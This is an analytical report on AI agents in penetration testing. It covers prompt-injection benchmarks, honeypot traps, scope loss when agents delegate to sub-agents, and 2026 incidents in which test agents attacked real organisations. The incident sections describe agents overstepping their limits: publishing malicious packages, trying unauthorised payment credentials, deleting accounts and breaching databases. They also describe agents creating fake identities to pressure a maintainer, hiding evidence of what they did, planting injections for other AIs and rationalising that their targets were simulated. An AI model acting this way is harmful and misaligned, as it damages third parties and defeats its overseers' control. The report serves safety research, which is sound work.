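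OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during part of a training run for the model mainly responsible for the incident. The timestamp case is one example that OpenAI chose, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports milder versions of the same behaviour in other settings. Across 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%.

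Any rule against bypassing the interface has to depend on which system the security agent is acting on, because bypassing the interface is often how the agent tests its target. If the target is an online shop, sending it a request that its pages do not offer is part of the test, but taking over the machine that runs the agent's own browser is overreach.

### Text that acts as an instruction

In a prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, a product review might contain an instruction for any AI system to send private data to an outside address. The user's request and the review both reach the model as text in the same prompt. The harness can label the review as untrusted data, but the model sometimes follows the instruction anyway.

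Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from 38,675 attacked pages, each paired with a clean copy. Of the injections, 32,187 came from real websites that a working browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with the original injection. After each failure, an AI system revised the injection using a record of what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

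| Agent's model | Original text | After revision | Revised, aiming to change the answer | Revised, aiming to change data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
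| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The original text is a better guide to what an agent might encounter by chance, while the revised text is closer to what a determined attacker would write. A website's owner could not normally watch a stranger's agent fail 63 times, but could test the text on the same model before the agent visits.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports lower success rates, from 0.5% to 8.5%, in a public competition where 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and conceal it. Much of the difference may arise because the competition counted single attempts instead of tasks. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would become a 27% chance of at least one success over 64 attempts, and an 8.5% chance would become more than 99%.

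Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With that sample, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban wrote the attacks by hand and argues that the high rates in other papers come largely from automatically optimised text, which fits the difference between the first two columns of the table. The same two models resisted attacks less well outside the browser, in a coding benchmark where malicious instructions in add-on skills succeeded up to 100% of the time. A coding agent with a browser can be attacked through either route, so a good result in browser tests does not show that it is safe.

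A model may follow an injection even if it can recognise it as an attack. In 74% of cases where a model followed one, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Sonnet's figure is higher than the 2.1% in the table, probably because here a model judged whether the agent had followed the text, whereas the table counts only attacks that met a fixed goal.

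A separate detector could screen pages before the agent reads them, but false alarms would keep some clean pages from the agent. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at detection, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. Chen and colleagues trained a small specialised detector that wrongly flagged 1% to 7%. False alarms could be more common in security work, where legitimate pages often contain text that looks like an attack.

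### Why security agents are more exposed

A security agent spends most of its time reading material that its target controls, including pages, error messages and files, whereas an office agent may occasionally visit a malicious page. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains that misleading content can redirect an agent without any change to its model. A security agent also has a shell and attack tools, so a successful injection can do more damage. Even if the target's owner cooperates, strangers may have written the site's reviews, usernames and support messages.

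Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had a malicious server attack an agent that was testing it. The agent ran on CAI, a framework for security agents, and the server tried 14 kinds of injection ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%), taking about 20 seconds on average. After the researchers added their own defences, none of 140 attempts succeeded. The first result shows that CAI was vulnerable in 2025, but the success rate may differ for other security agents. The second is weaker evidence, because Mayoral-Vilches works for the company behind CAI and the test reused attacks the team already knew about. An attacker who could revise the injected text might still succeed.

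Some defenders now set these traps deliberately. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the idea to late 2024, when researchers began adding prompt injections to honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers. One of these systems, Mantis, has a mode that leads the attacking agent to compromise its own operator's machine. An authorised tester's agent could run into the same trap.

A decoy can mislead an agent with false evidence alone, without containing any instruction. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents kept acting on false evidence even after they had identified the trap. It also describes a system that reduced the success rate of attacks from 95.8% to 79.2% by placing decoy pages beside a vulnerable one. In an authorised test, decoys could cause an agent to waste effort, miss a flaw or report one that does not exist.

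The attack frameworks that *Rouxii* (2026) examined had no explicit way to tell a real service from a decoy, or honeypot. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Rouxii's own agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, compared with 19% without them. But the clues describe publicly available honeypots, and a defender who builds a new one can leave those clues out.

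## What is gained and lost when an agent hands work to sub-agents?

Web pages, tool output and failed repairs fill up an agent's prompt. The agent can keep its prompt shorter by giving part of the task to a sub-agent, which reads the material in its own prompt and returns only an answer. The harness permits this and supplies a tool for it, unlike the unauthorised contact that can arise between agents in separate runs.

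### How a handover works

The delegating agent, called the parent, splits the task into parts, ideally independent ones, and writes instructions for each sub-agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends telling the sub-agent the exact question, the sources it may use, the actions it may take, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

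The sub-agent then runs its own loop. In *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing long histories, the sub-agent's tool calls stay private and the parent receives only the final answer. The parent merges the answers and decides whether to delegate more work or finish. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, only the parent may declare the whole task complete, and it must check every requirement first.

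Some harnesses also offer a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the parent's entire prompt. A fork loses no detail, but it also inherits conclusions the parent has since dropped. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) reports that this harmed some smaller models, which can act on the old conclusion even when the evidence in their prompt contains the right answer.

### Parallel work, fresh prompts and their costs

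Sub-agents can follow several leads at once. When a scan turns up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately starts a sub-agent to examine it in the background. It had 2.82 sub-agents active on average. In the same study, one human tester noted a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it, though other testers reported it.

A fresh prompt can also save tokens. In the earlier example of a 200-action run, the harness sent about 20 million tokens. Four sub-agents with 50 actions each would need about 5 million, because their prompts stay short. The saving disappears if each sub-agent needs 100 actions because it has to rediscover what the parent or the others have already found.

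Some of the extra work is duplication. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In a Minecraft crafting task, one agent in a team looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. A single agent finished a similar task in three steps.

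The parent also has to rely on answers it has not checked. A sub-agent may not say in its final message whether it tested a claim or assumed it. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central agent checked their work. These factors measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

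### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

The university study is the most realistic test of delegation in security work. Lin and colleagues paid ten professional testers $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. For a fair comparison, they scored ARTEMIS only on its first ten hours. They gave each valid finding 1 to 8 points for severity, plus a score for how hard it was to detect and exploit. They gave less credit for a finding that the tester confirmed but did not exploit.

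The table shows the agents that submitted findings and the two best human testers.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Findings | Valid | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
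| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Eight of the ten human testers submitted only valid findings. The scoring did not penalize invalid ones, so false alarms did not lower ARTEMIS's rank, although a client would have spent time investigating them.

The version of ARTEMIS that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 an hour in the paper's abstract is for the GPT-5 version, which placed seventh. Neither figure includes the pay of the researcher who watched every session.

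ARTEMIS had two main weaknesses besides its trouble with graphical pages. It sometimes misread results, such as reporting a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also tended to submit a finding and move on, whereas the best human testers dug deeper. On one remote-control device, ARTEMIS reported minor configuration errors but missed a flaw, found by 80% of the human testers, that gave control of a Windows machine. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them.

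The conditions differed from a normal penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The study also had too few participants for statistical tests.

ARTEMIS scored far higher than Codex or CyAgent with the same GPT-5 model, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its harness. The harness includes sub-agents, but also notes, a checking module and the ability to restart after a session ends. ARTEMIS also ran for much longer than Codex, which gave it more time to find flaws. The researchers did not test ARTEMIS without sub-agents, so the study can't show how much delegation contributed. On Cybench's short challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9% with GPT-5, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

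### Does delegation help at the same budget?

*COHORT* (2026), which tests agents that defend a simulated network, shows why the budget matters. A single agent produced a working defence in 10.7% of attempts, at $0.09 each, while a team did so in 46.7%, at $0.47 each. The single agent could therefore try five times for roughly the same money. If those attempts were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one worked, which is close to the team's rate, but someone would have to be able to tell which attempt worked.

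There is also a theoretical argument for a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let C be everything a single agent can read, M a message written from C for another agent, and Y the correct answer. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that uses its prompt perfectly could write the same summary and reason from that, so it can do at least as well as the team.

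Real models use long prompts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team can outperform a single agent when this problem is bad enough. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. In a penetration test, sub-agents bring back new information from machines that the parent has not examined, so the inequality does not settle whether delegation helps there.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require several facts, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy and the best type of team 38.0%. At 100 tokens, the best type of team led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but they think this is too few tokens for useful reasoning.

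Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets on tasks that require many actions. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate searches, and up to 70.0% worse on crafting tasks, where each step depends on the one before. On software repairs, every type of team did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, which include some security work, results ranged from 2% better to 19% worse. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the smaller differences may be chance. A penetration test includes both kinds of work, because scanning a network splits easily but moving through it from machine to machine does not.

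The most relevant security experiment, *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), compares five arrangements of agents under matched budgets, using 600 runs on 20 small targets with one known flaw each. Agents working independently found the flaw in 64.2% of their runs, while the other four arrangements, including a single agent, averaged about 46%. The single agent cost the least per confirmed flaw, at $0.058. Independent agents may do well here mainly because the system gets several separate chances to find one flaw. The experiment does not test whether a parent agent can coordinate a long attack across a network.

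Other results are mixed. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review, reports that single-agent systems can outperform most multi-agent ones on capture-the-flag tasks, and that newer models have less need to divide work just to fit it into their prompts. But in *SwarmBench* (2026), a team of agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single agent with the same budget on three of four general tasks. Delegation therefore seems most useful for broad searches with independent parts, and a single agent is a sensible default when each step depends on the one before.

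### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in 1,642 transcripts into 14 types, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Ignoring a task requirement accounts for 11.8% of the failures, and withholding information for only 0.85%.

The second figure may understate the danger in security work. The transcripts include no security tasks, and a reviewer can spot withheld information only by noticing that one agent had it and another needed it. A sub-agent that breaks a rule it never received can also seem to have behaved correctly when a reviewer checks its actions against the instructions it was given.

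A more recent taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. It covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. An agent can leave its scope and still get the right answer, so a taxonomy like this would miss many scope violations. Other researchers try to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes one such tool, AgenTracer, whose training data includes transcripts with deliberately inserted faults.

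Huang and colleagues found similar problems in penetration-testing systems that divide work among modules. Scan results did not always reach the module that planned the attack, and systems without a shared memory repeated scans and password checks. Single agents generally kept track of context better than these systems did in their original form. Passing structured results between modules raised the share of completed subtasks by 12 to 16 percentage points, and adding a shared memory raised it by 4 to 14.

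The exact gains are doubtful, however. For each of the three systems, the original completion rate and the gains from five improvements add up to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had measured each improvement separately.

### How a scope limit disappears

Suppose the practice shop sends its orders to another company's warehouse server. This time the tester writes down a limit, but the parent agent leaves it out when summarising the task for a sub-agent.

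| Stage | Text | Limit included? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester to parent | Find out whether customers can read each other's orders. Do not contact the warehouse server. | Yes |
| Parent to sub-agent | Find out whether customers can read each other's orders. Check every system that stores them. | No |
| Sub-agent to parent | Yes, customers can read each other's orders. | No |
| Parent to tester | The shop exposes other customers' orders. | No |

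The sub-agent finds the warehouse server and tests it, as instructed. The final report looks like a success and does not mention the server. The parent's transcript also shows no contact with the server, and the sub-agent's transcript contains no rule against testing it.

To notice the overreach, a reviewer needs the tester's original words, the exact instructions sent to the sub-agent, and all the sub-agent's tool calls with their destinations. The log also has to link each sub-agent to its parent. The reviewer can then compare every destination with the original scope and tell whether the sub-agent ignored the limit or never received it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that OpenHands records delegation in the same stream of events as other actions, which is a suitable starting point. OpenHands also condenses that history, so the reviewer would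 need the full version.

The simplest precaution is for the harness to copy the tester's limits word for word into every sub-agent's instructions. ARTEMIS checks whether findings are in scope, but that can't replace this precaution, because the check happens after the sub-agent has contacted the machine and doesn't cover contacts that produce no finding.

A harness can also enforce the scope as a set of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as the permitted resources R, actions A and types of data D, plus a set X of forbidden combinations of actions. When a parent with scope 1 delegates to a sub-agent with scope 2, the result is

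(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both its own scope and the parent's, and every prohibition in either scope applies. If the parent may contact the shop and the software store, and the sub-agent's settings allow the shop and the warehouse server, the sub-agent may contact only the shop. *DelegateGuard* (2026) is stricter and refuses the handover if the sub-agent would receive any permission that the parent lacks.

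Existing products do not always work this way. According to the Claude Code handbook, some of the parent agent's more permissive modes override a stricter mode set for a sub-agent. Interactive sessions usually start in one of these permissive modes.

Permissions are also only as precise as the harness's list of actions. If the list has one entry for all shell commands, the harness can't distinguish a command that contacts the shop from one that contacts the warehouse server. Blocking the warehouse server's address on the network would stop the second command even if no instruction mentioned the limit.

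## What happened when test agents could reach the real internet?

A test can also lack a limit from the start because the people who set it up left it out or misunderstood what the machines could reach. In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, each discovered that agents had attacked real organisations or people during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's agents had internet access by mistake, while AISI had allowed it on purpose.

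Much of the debate about these incidents is over what the models believed about their surroundings. Researchers can infer this only from the reasoning a model writes out, its answers to questions, and what it does when the evidence changes. In these incidents, those three sources often support different conclusions.

### How Anthropic's agents got online

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that helps AI developers test their models. According to the prompt, the agent was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could search.

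In September, Anthropic published a longer reassessment, which added a fourth incident and changed the company's interpretation of the first three. Much of the new evidence comes from replays, in which researchers copied a transcript up to a chosen action, sometimes edited the text, and let the model continue. Replays can show whether a piece of evidence affects what the model does. But the copied transcript also includes any earlier harmful actions, which may make the model more likely to continue them.

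### A company with a real namesake

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the website of a real company with almost the same name.

In four runs of this exercise, the agents took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run described above, the agent also downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped attacking only when it lost access.

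Within a few actions of finding the site, the model noted that it was real. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the company really existed, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

Opus 4.7 apparently inferred that it had permission because of the company's name and because it could reach the site from the exercise network. In its reasoning, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. A human tester following NIST's guide would have confirmed who owned the addresses before starting.

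### From a package account to a search for money

During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read in a document that the fictional company's staff would install a certain software package. The package did not exist, so the agent decided to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Anthropic thinks this might have been the intended solution if the registry had been part of the simulation.

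To publish the package, the agent needed an account, which led to a series of further needs.

| What the agent needed | What it was for | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An account with the package registry | Publishing the package | Registration required an email address |
| An email address | Opening the account | The agent tried many providers and ran into a demand for a phone number |
| A phone number | Opening an email account | It found no free one |
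| Money | Paying for a phone number | It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, without success |

The agent eventually backtracked and found a free email provider that the registry accepted. It had chosen its plan by about action 69 and published the package around action 1,395 of 1,881. If everything in between counts as infrastructure work, about 70% of the run's actions were overhead. That is much higher than Lu and Chen's results suggest for ordinary vulnerability research, but this was a single extreme run.

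Trying to pay with credentials it had no right to use was overreach by the agent, even though the immediate aim was only to get a phone number. Each step made sense as a way to complete the one before, and opening an email account does not look like an attack. But an agent that checks only whether a step helps with the previous one can end up acting far outside its task.

The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One scanner exposed its login details, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. The run timed out while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

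Early on, at action 81, Mythos 5 had written that the registry's protection against automated visitors "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It concluded this partly because it did not recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof of staging. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

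The model could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run individually, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. These figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But the other 72% of the time, it described the evidence as part of the simulation.

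Its answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to the plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible effects on real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250, then almost to zero after the harness first compacted the history, and stayed there while the agent published the package. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40%. Compaction adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the model's stated belief evidently depended partly on how the harness had summarised the history.

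### A target that switched itself off

The third incident involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model worked on its intended target until the environment shut that machine down after 24 hours, as configured. The model then searched for the machine and reached the public internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model tested whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens. It found a genuine security certificate, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to indicate a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

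The agent then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its own target on the network were assigned to other contestants. It broke into one of them, which belonged to a real company. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, some runs might continue until the budget runs out.

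The model was much more likely to stop when it had an official way to do so. In another replay, the instructions included a command for ending a task that a fault had made impossible, and promised no penalty for using it. The model then always stopped within four turns of discovering that the target was dead.

### The agent that tried to give up

In the fourth incident, from January 2026, that command did not work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. The model tried seven more times during the run.

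In between, the agent looked for another way to complete the task and found the same route to the internet as the research model. It gained administrator access to another organisation's machine, collected more login details, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

This model never described its surroundings as a simulation. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it referred to the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected to the exercise in only 1% of passages, and it never asked whether it had permission. Anthropic considers the incident less worrying than the other three, largely because the agent tried to stop. Anthropic has not studied this model as closely as the others.

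### What would have stopped the agents?

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents, changing the evidence at key points to see whether the models would still continue. The table shows the percentage of replays in which they did.

| Model | Original transcript | Different evidence | Explicit statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% with a record showing that the company was years old | 23% with a notice on the site forbidding access; 0% with a note from the operator |
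| Mythos 5 | About 45% | About 45% with stronger signs of a real system | 0% by the original route when a tool output stated that the host was on the public internet |
| Research model | 94.5% | 100% with a fictitious company name | 0% when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real |

The rows measure different things. The figure for Opus 4.7 includes harmless contact, such as reading a public page, while the figure for the research model covers any replay in which it did not back off within ten actions. Adding signs that the target was real made almost no difference to what Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 did. At the point shown in the table, Mythos 5 mentioned that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them, but it went ahead about as often.

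An explicit statement worked much better, but in 22% of the replays that included one, Mythos 5 still tried to find a way to publish by looking for a simulated registry instead.

The timing of an instruction also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this was the last input before Mythos 5 acted, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% after one turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. The other two models showed the same pattern.

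These results complicate Anthropic's earlier claim that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. A prompt normally states the scope once, at the start, and these runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. But the replays began when the agent was already pursuing a harmful plan, and an instruction at the start of the run might have kept it from forming one. A harness could also repeat the scope before each action that contacts a new system.

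### AISI's test with deliberate access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge. AISI had allowed the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

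Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agent had searched for words related to its task and appeared to have mistaken the project for one connected to that task.

The agent submitted the code, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting another identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

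The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It planted prompt injections where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of this, but says several attempts failed only because a person was vigilant.

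AISI regards the deception as the main difference from the earlier incidents. According to the security news site The Record, AISI considers the agent's main strategy social rather than technical. Earlier deception documented by METR targeted automated graders, not people. The Record also reports that the smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning seemed at one point to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

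Two faults in the setup probably contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. The instructions also did not forbid social engineering or acting on the open internet. AISI explains that such prohibitions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The university study, by contrast, had ruled out phishing in writing.

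The faulty prompts can't fully explain this behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had the information it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### Did Mythos 5 think the maintainer was real?

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of this behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

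The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a standard compaction summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether proceeding would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked no less often.

This result is worse than what Anthropic found in the package incident, where one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. The difference may come from the wording or from where the information appeared. An agent might give less weight to a fact in a summary of past work than to one in new tool output, much as the scope reminder lost its effect after a few turns. No published experiment seems to have compared the two directly.

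The same investigation found similar problems in models from other developers, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

A simulated replication has a weakness because any reasoning that describes the target as simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for Mythos 5, since its reasoning included the same kind of justification on the real internet. A model that can't reliably distinguish a simulation from the real internet will eventually apply that justification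 to a real target.

### Cases outside security exercises

The Indian Express lists Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents in 2026. Kumari writes that a case involving Meta's model Muse Spark exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

Anthropic later found unwanted actions on live websites in evaluations unrelated to hacking. In one case described in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to perform example tasks on random web pages. It found a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip through the form. The police system marked the tip as spam.

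In another case, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph had been taken. It could not click on a government property map to check its guesses, so it found access tokens (strings that grant access to a service) and used them to request data directly from the map's server. In a statistics task, it requested a token from a state agency's site to avoid a fee that visitors were supposed to pay. OpenAI also confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with government websites, including those of the US Commerce Department.

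The map case involved both a browser problem and overreach. The agent had a legitimate reason to consult the map, but the site's owner had not authorised a test, and using the tokens went beyond what an ordinary visitor could do.

Anthropic said in its September reassessment that the misbehaviour in its security incidents was unlikely in ordinary use. These cases also cast some doubt on that claim, because the photograph and statistics tasks did not tell the agents to attack anything. But the tasks were still evaluations, and the agents' actions were much less harmful than breaking into a company's database.

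### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. An operational failure is a mistake by the people and systems around the model, such as leaving a network connected. In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

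The agents reached the internet through a connection that was already open, not by breaking out of a sealed environment. Their prompt had given them a false belief about the internet. None of them pursued a goal of its own, and the most recent model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Opus 4.7's behavior was an obvious problem for this interpretation because it kept attacking a company it knew was real. Anthropic responded that the model assumed the company was part of the challenge. The replays partly support this, because a notice forbidding access greatly reduced its attacks. A capture-the-flag task also instructs the model to attack something, and the prompt had not said what was off limits. But the model had hardly considered whether a real company would agree to be attacked. Even if the company had given permission, deleting a user's account is hard to justify when the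 task only required finding a name.

The false statement about internet access also explains less than it first seemed to. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation had little influence on what it did, unless it was explicitly corrected. In AISI's exercise, the operators deliberately gave the same model internet access, and it went on to deceive people. The research model's decision to stop, Anthropic's most hopeful evidence, was rare in replays.

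Anthropic has since changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to both operational security and alignment. The September reassessment identifies two alignment problems. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

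It is less clear whether the models were deceiving themselves or their readers. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called it simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that operators would not read its answer, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests it sometimes held back doubts, but it could have been responding to a different question.

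The evidence that training made a difference is better. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting that something was impossible instead of working around the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

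Training may also have encouraged models to assume that everything is simulated. Many training tasks use imitation websites, so the assumption is usually correct there. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used it to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour. However, this rate did not rise during training, and Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

Models also behaved differently in the same situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, it held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. The setup was identical, so it can't alone explain what Mythos 5 did. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours. These replays covered only one turn and began with another model's actions, so they are a poor guide to a model's behaviour over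 a whole run.

The operational faults were still serious. A properly sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a working abort command alone might have prevented the fourth. In three of the four, the agents had also failed to solve the task or lost their target before they turned to outside systems. AISI's faulty prompts created similar pressure. An evaluator can fix all of these problems without changing the model.

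Operational fixes help less when the work requires contact with real systems. A penetration test of a live network has no sealed copy to use instead, and a tester may need internet access to install tools. Network rules can restrict which addresses an agent reaches, but the agent must still judge whether deleting a record or impersonating an employee is acceptable. In such work, the alignment problems in these incidents matter more than the misconfigured network.

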